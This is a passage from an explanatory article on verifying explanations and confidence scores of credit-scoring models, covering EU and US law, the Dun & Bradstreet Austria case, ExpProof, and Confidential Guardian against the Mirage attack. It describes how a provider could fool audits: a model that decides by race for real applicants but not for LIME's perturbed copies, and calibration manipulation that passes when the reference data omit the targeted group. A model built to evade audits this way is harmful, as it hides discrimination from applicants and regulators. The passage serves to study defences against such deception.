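A regulator could reduce the provider's freedom by prescribing one explanation method, its settings and its comparison data. Bordt and colleagues object that there is no objective reason to prefer one explanation over another. But even a somewhat arbitrary rule can stop a provider from choosing case by case, as accounting rules do. The harder problem is that the provider still chooses the model and, once it knows the prescribed method, can design a model so that the method gives misleading explanations.

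Bordt and colleagues also argue that explanations become redundant once an examiner can query the model. Checking whether an explanation fits the model requires such access, and an examiner who has it can test for discrimination directly. They object only to relying on the provider's explanations, and accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They leave open how much an examiner can establish from queries alone.

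A provider could also avoid the need for such explanations by using a model simple enough to read, like the lender's points rule. Bordt and colleagues expected these models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing them with a dishonest provider.

### What the law requires

When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, scholars disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does when a decision is fully automated and significantly affects the person. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a clear and accessible form.

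The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling people how different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the lender in the example could comply in part by naming the missing €10,000 of income. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

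Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. An affected person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also applies when a human makes the final decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems.

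Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but obligations that the amendment does not address keep their original dates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. However, the rules defining which of these systems count as high-risk will apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. A private company's system already in use by that date will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

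US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit and name the principal ones. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough under the regulation, as quoted in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. The CFPB's official commentary says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". However, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Which reasons are "principal" can depend on the attribution method, so lenders still have the kind of choice that worries Bordt and colleagues.

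The US rule requires accurate reasons and the GDPR requires an account of what the company actually did, but none of the three provisions requires the company to give an explanation that the recipient can verify. An applicant who receives a false explanation has a legal claim but may never find out. An authority is in a better position, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from a company and binds its staff to secrecy.

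### A very good score and a refusal

The Austrian dispute behind the Court's ruling shows why verification matters. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing.

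The Vienna court that referred the case saw "clear indications" that this information was false. It asked whether the GDPR entitles people to check what a company tells them, because otherwise any company could give false information. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union describes what the person must be able to understand but does not mention a right to check the information herself.

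An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a practical way to check the explanation. The company would disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. If people with the same values had received much lower scores, she would know something was wrong. But the list contains other people's data, so a court or authority might have to make the comparison for her.

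This is the closest real case to the manipulations described in the earlier sections, all of which researchers carried out as experiments. The discrepancy the Vienna court described does not prove deliberate deception, since an error or a second score used for a different purpose could also produce one. The lack of a proven case does not show that companies are honest either, because a successful manipulation leaves the customer with a plausible explanation and no reason to complain.

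### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

Companies keep their models secret partly to protect their business. This secrecy makes it easier to use one model for decisions and another for explanations. Two cryptographic tools can prevent that substitution without making the model public.

To commit to a model, the bank runs the model's weights through a mathematical function and publishes the short string that comes out. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later find different weights that match it.

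A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which one is red. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

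In *ExpProof*, the secret is the model's weights, and the statement is that the bank calculated this decision and this explanation from them correctly. The bank sends one short file in place of the 20 rounds. The procedure has four steps:

1. The bank publishes commitments to its weights and to a secret random number. LIME's settings are either public or also committed.
2. An applicant submits an application and adds a random number of their own.
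3. The bank returns the decision, a LIME explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

LIME alters its copies of the application at random, so the bank could repeat the process until race happened to drop down the list. ExpProof prevents this by using the sum of the two random numbers to determine the copies. The bank fixes its number first and cannot predict the applicant's, so neither side can steer the result.

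The proof must also show that LIME fitted its linear model properly. Repeating the whole fit inside a proof would be slow, so the bank shows only that its result is close to the best possible one:

$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\;\le\;\ell(w)-g(u,v)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell(w)$ is the error of the linear model that the bank submits, including LIME's penalty for large weights, and $\ell(w^*)$ is the smallest error that any linear model could achieve. Nobody needs to know $\ell(w^*)$, because $g(u,v)$ is easy to calculate and never exceeds it. If the submitted model has an error of 12.3 and $g(u,v)$ is 12.2, its error is at most 0.1 above the minimum.

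### What ExpProof costs and what it guarantees

The team tested ExpProof on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than a thousand weights each, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each LIME explanation used 300 altered copies, compared with LIME's usual 5,000. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which the proof software required, lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

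The table gives the resource requirements for the neural networks on a server with 64 processors. BorderLIME is a variant for applicants far from the approval threshold. Nearly all altered copies of such an application get the same decision, so LIME has nothing to explain. BorderLIME searches for the nearest case with the opposite decision and explains the model around that case.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
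|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.2 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10 KB | 18 KB |

Proofs for other versions of LIME took up to about 1.5 minutes. At 1.2 minutes per proof, 1,000 refusals a day would keep one of a lender's servers of this kind busy for about 20 hours, while applicants could check their proofs almost instantly. But many lenders use much larger models, and the experiments don't show how the computing time would grow.

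ExpProof prevents a bank from inventing an explanation, computing it from a different model or changing LIME's settings for one applicant. With a proof attached, the woman in the Austrian case would have known that her very good score came from the committed model, and could have asked why the operator refused her anyway. For this to work, everyone must check against the same published commitment, or the company could commit to a different model for each customer.

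Bordt and colleagues' objection still applies to choices the bank makes before committing. The bank can compare several models and LIME settings, then commit to the combination that hides the most. A regulator could prescribe the settings, but the bank would still choose the model.

### An honest run of LIME on a dishonest model

A bank can pass ExpProof's check with a classifier that decides by race for real applicants and by a harmless feature for the artificial copies LIME creates. The proof is valid because the bank used one model throughout and ran LIME correctly, even though the explanation leaves out race.

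The ExpProof paper acknowledges this limit. The model's general design is public, so the bank could not openly attach a separate detector. It could still try to train an ordinary network to behave the same way. The experiments did not include such a network, so they don't show whether one as small as theirs could learn this behavior.

The paper suggests a further proof that the bank trained its model honestly. Rabanser and colleagues consider existing methods for this feasible only for simple models. Even for those, the proof would show only that the bank followed a stated procedure on stated data, and someone would have to examine both for signs of manipulation.

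Auditors could make better use of the same cryptography by asking for proofs of decisions instead of proofs of explanations. They could submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender and require proof that every answer came from the committed model. This would follow Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the model directly while letting the company keep it secret. ExpProof cites earlier work that proves properties such as fairness and accuracy for secret models.

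### Proving that confidence scores are calibrated

Rabanser and colleagues designed Confidential Guardian as a safeguard against their own Mirage attack. It proves a property of the model's confidence scores rather than of an explanation. The provider commits to its model and proves that it ran the model correctly on a set of reference cases with known outcomes. The protocol then calculates the calibration error in each confidence bin, and the auditor learns only whether every error is within an agreed tolerance.

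Mirage left errors of 0.09 to 0.58 in the bins it targeted on the five datasets, so a tolerance of 0.08 would have caught all five attacked models. Honest models can fail a stricter tolerance. The two image models had average calibration errors of nearly 0.07 before the attack, so at least one bin in each would have exceeded a tolerance of 0.05. The auditor therefore has to set the tolerance for each kind of model.

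The time required depends heavily on the model's size. Rabanser and colleagues measured it on a laptop and partly estimated it for the image models. The last column is that time multiplied by 1,000, the number of reference cases.

| Data | Time per case | Data exchanged per case | Time for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 0.03 seconds | 0.4 MB | 33 seconds |
| Credit | 0.42 seconds | 2.8 MB | 7 minutes |
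| Adult Income | 0.73 seconds | 4.8 MB | 12 minutes |
| Faces | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB | nearly 4 days |
| CIFAR-100 | under 333 seconds | under 1.27 GB | under 4 days |

An audit of a small lending model therefore takes few computing resources. Auditing the face model on 1,000 cases would also require exchanging more than a terabyte of data, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest using fewer cases or spreading the work over several computers.

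The secrecy that makes the protocol acceptable to companies also limits what an auditor can learn from a failed result. The auditor does not find out which bin failed or who was in it, so cannot look for what those people have in common. The auditor would need more information from the lender to determine whether it has targeted young applicants with low credit scores.

### When the reference data miss the affected group

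Confidential Guardian can detect Mirage only if the reference data include enough people from the group that the lender targeted. In the earlier example, the bin around 60% confidence held 200 people from that group and 400 others, and accuracy was 11 points above the reported confidence. The gap shrinks to 3 points if the reference data include only 40 people from the group, and disappears if they include none. The lender would then pass with a valid proof, because the model is calibrated for everyone in the reference data.

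Who supplies these data therefore matters as much as the cryptography. Rabanser and colleagues prefer that the auditor supply them, since a dishonest lender could leave the group out. They would accept the provider's own data where there is less reason to suspect the provider, such as when a hospital checks the quality of its software. Independent data cost more, and the auditor must keep them from the lender until the lender has committed to its model. A lender that saw them earlier could train the model to report normal confidence for exactly those people.
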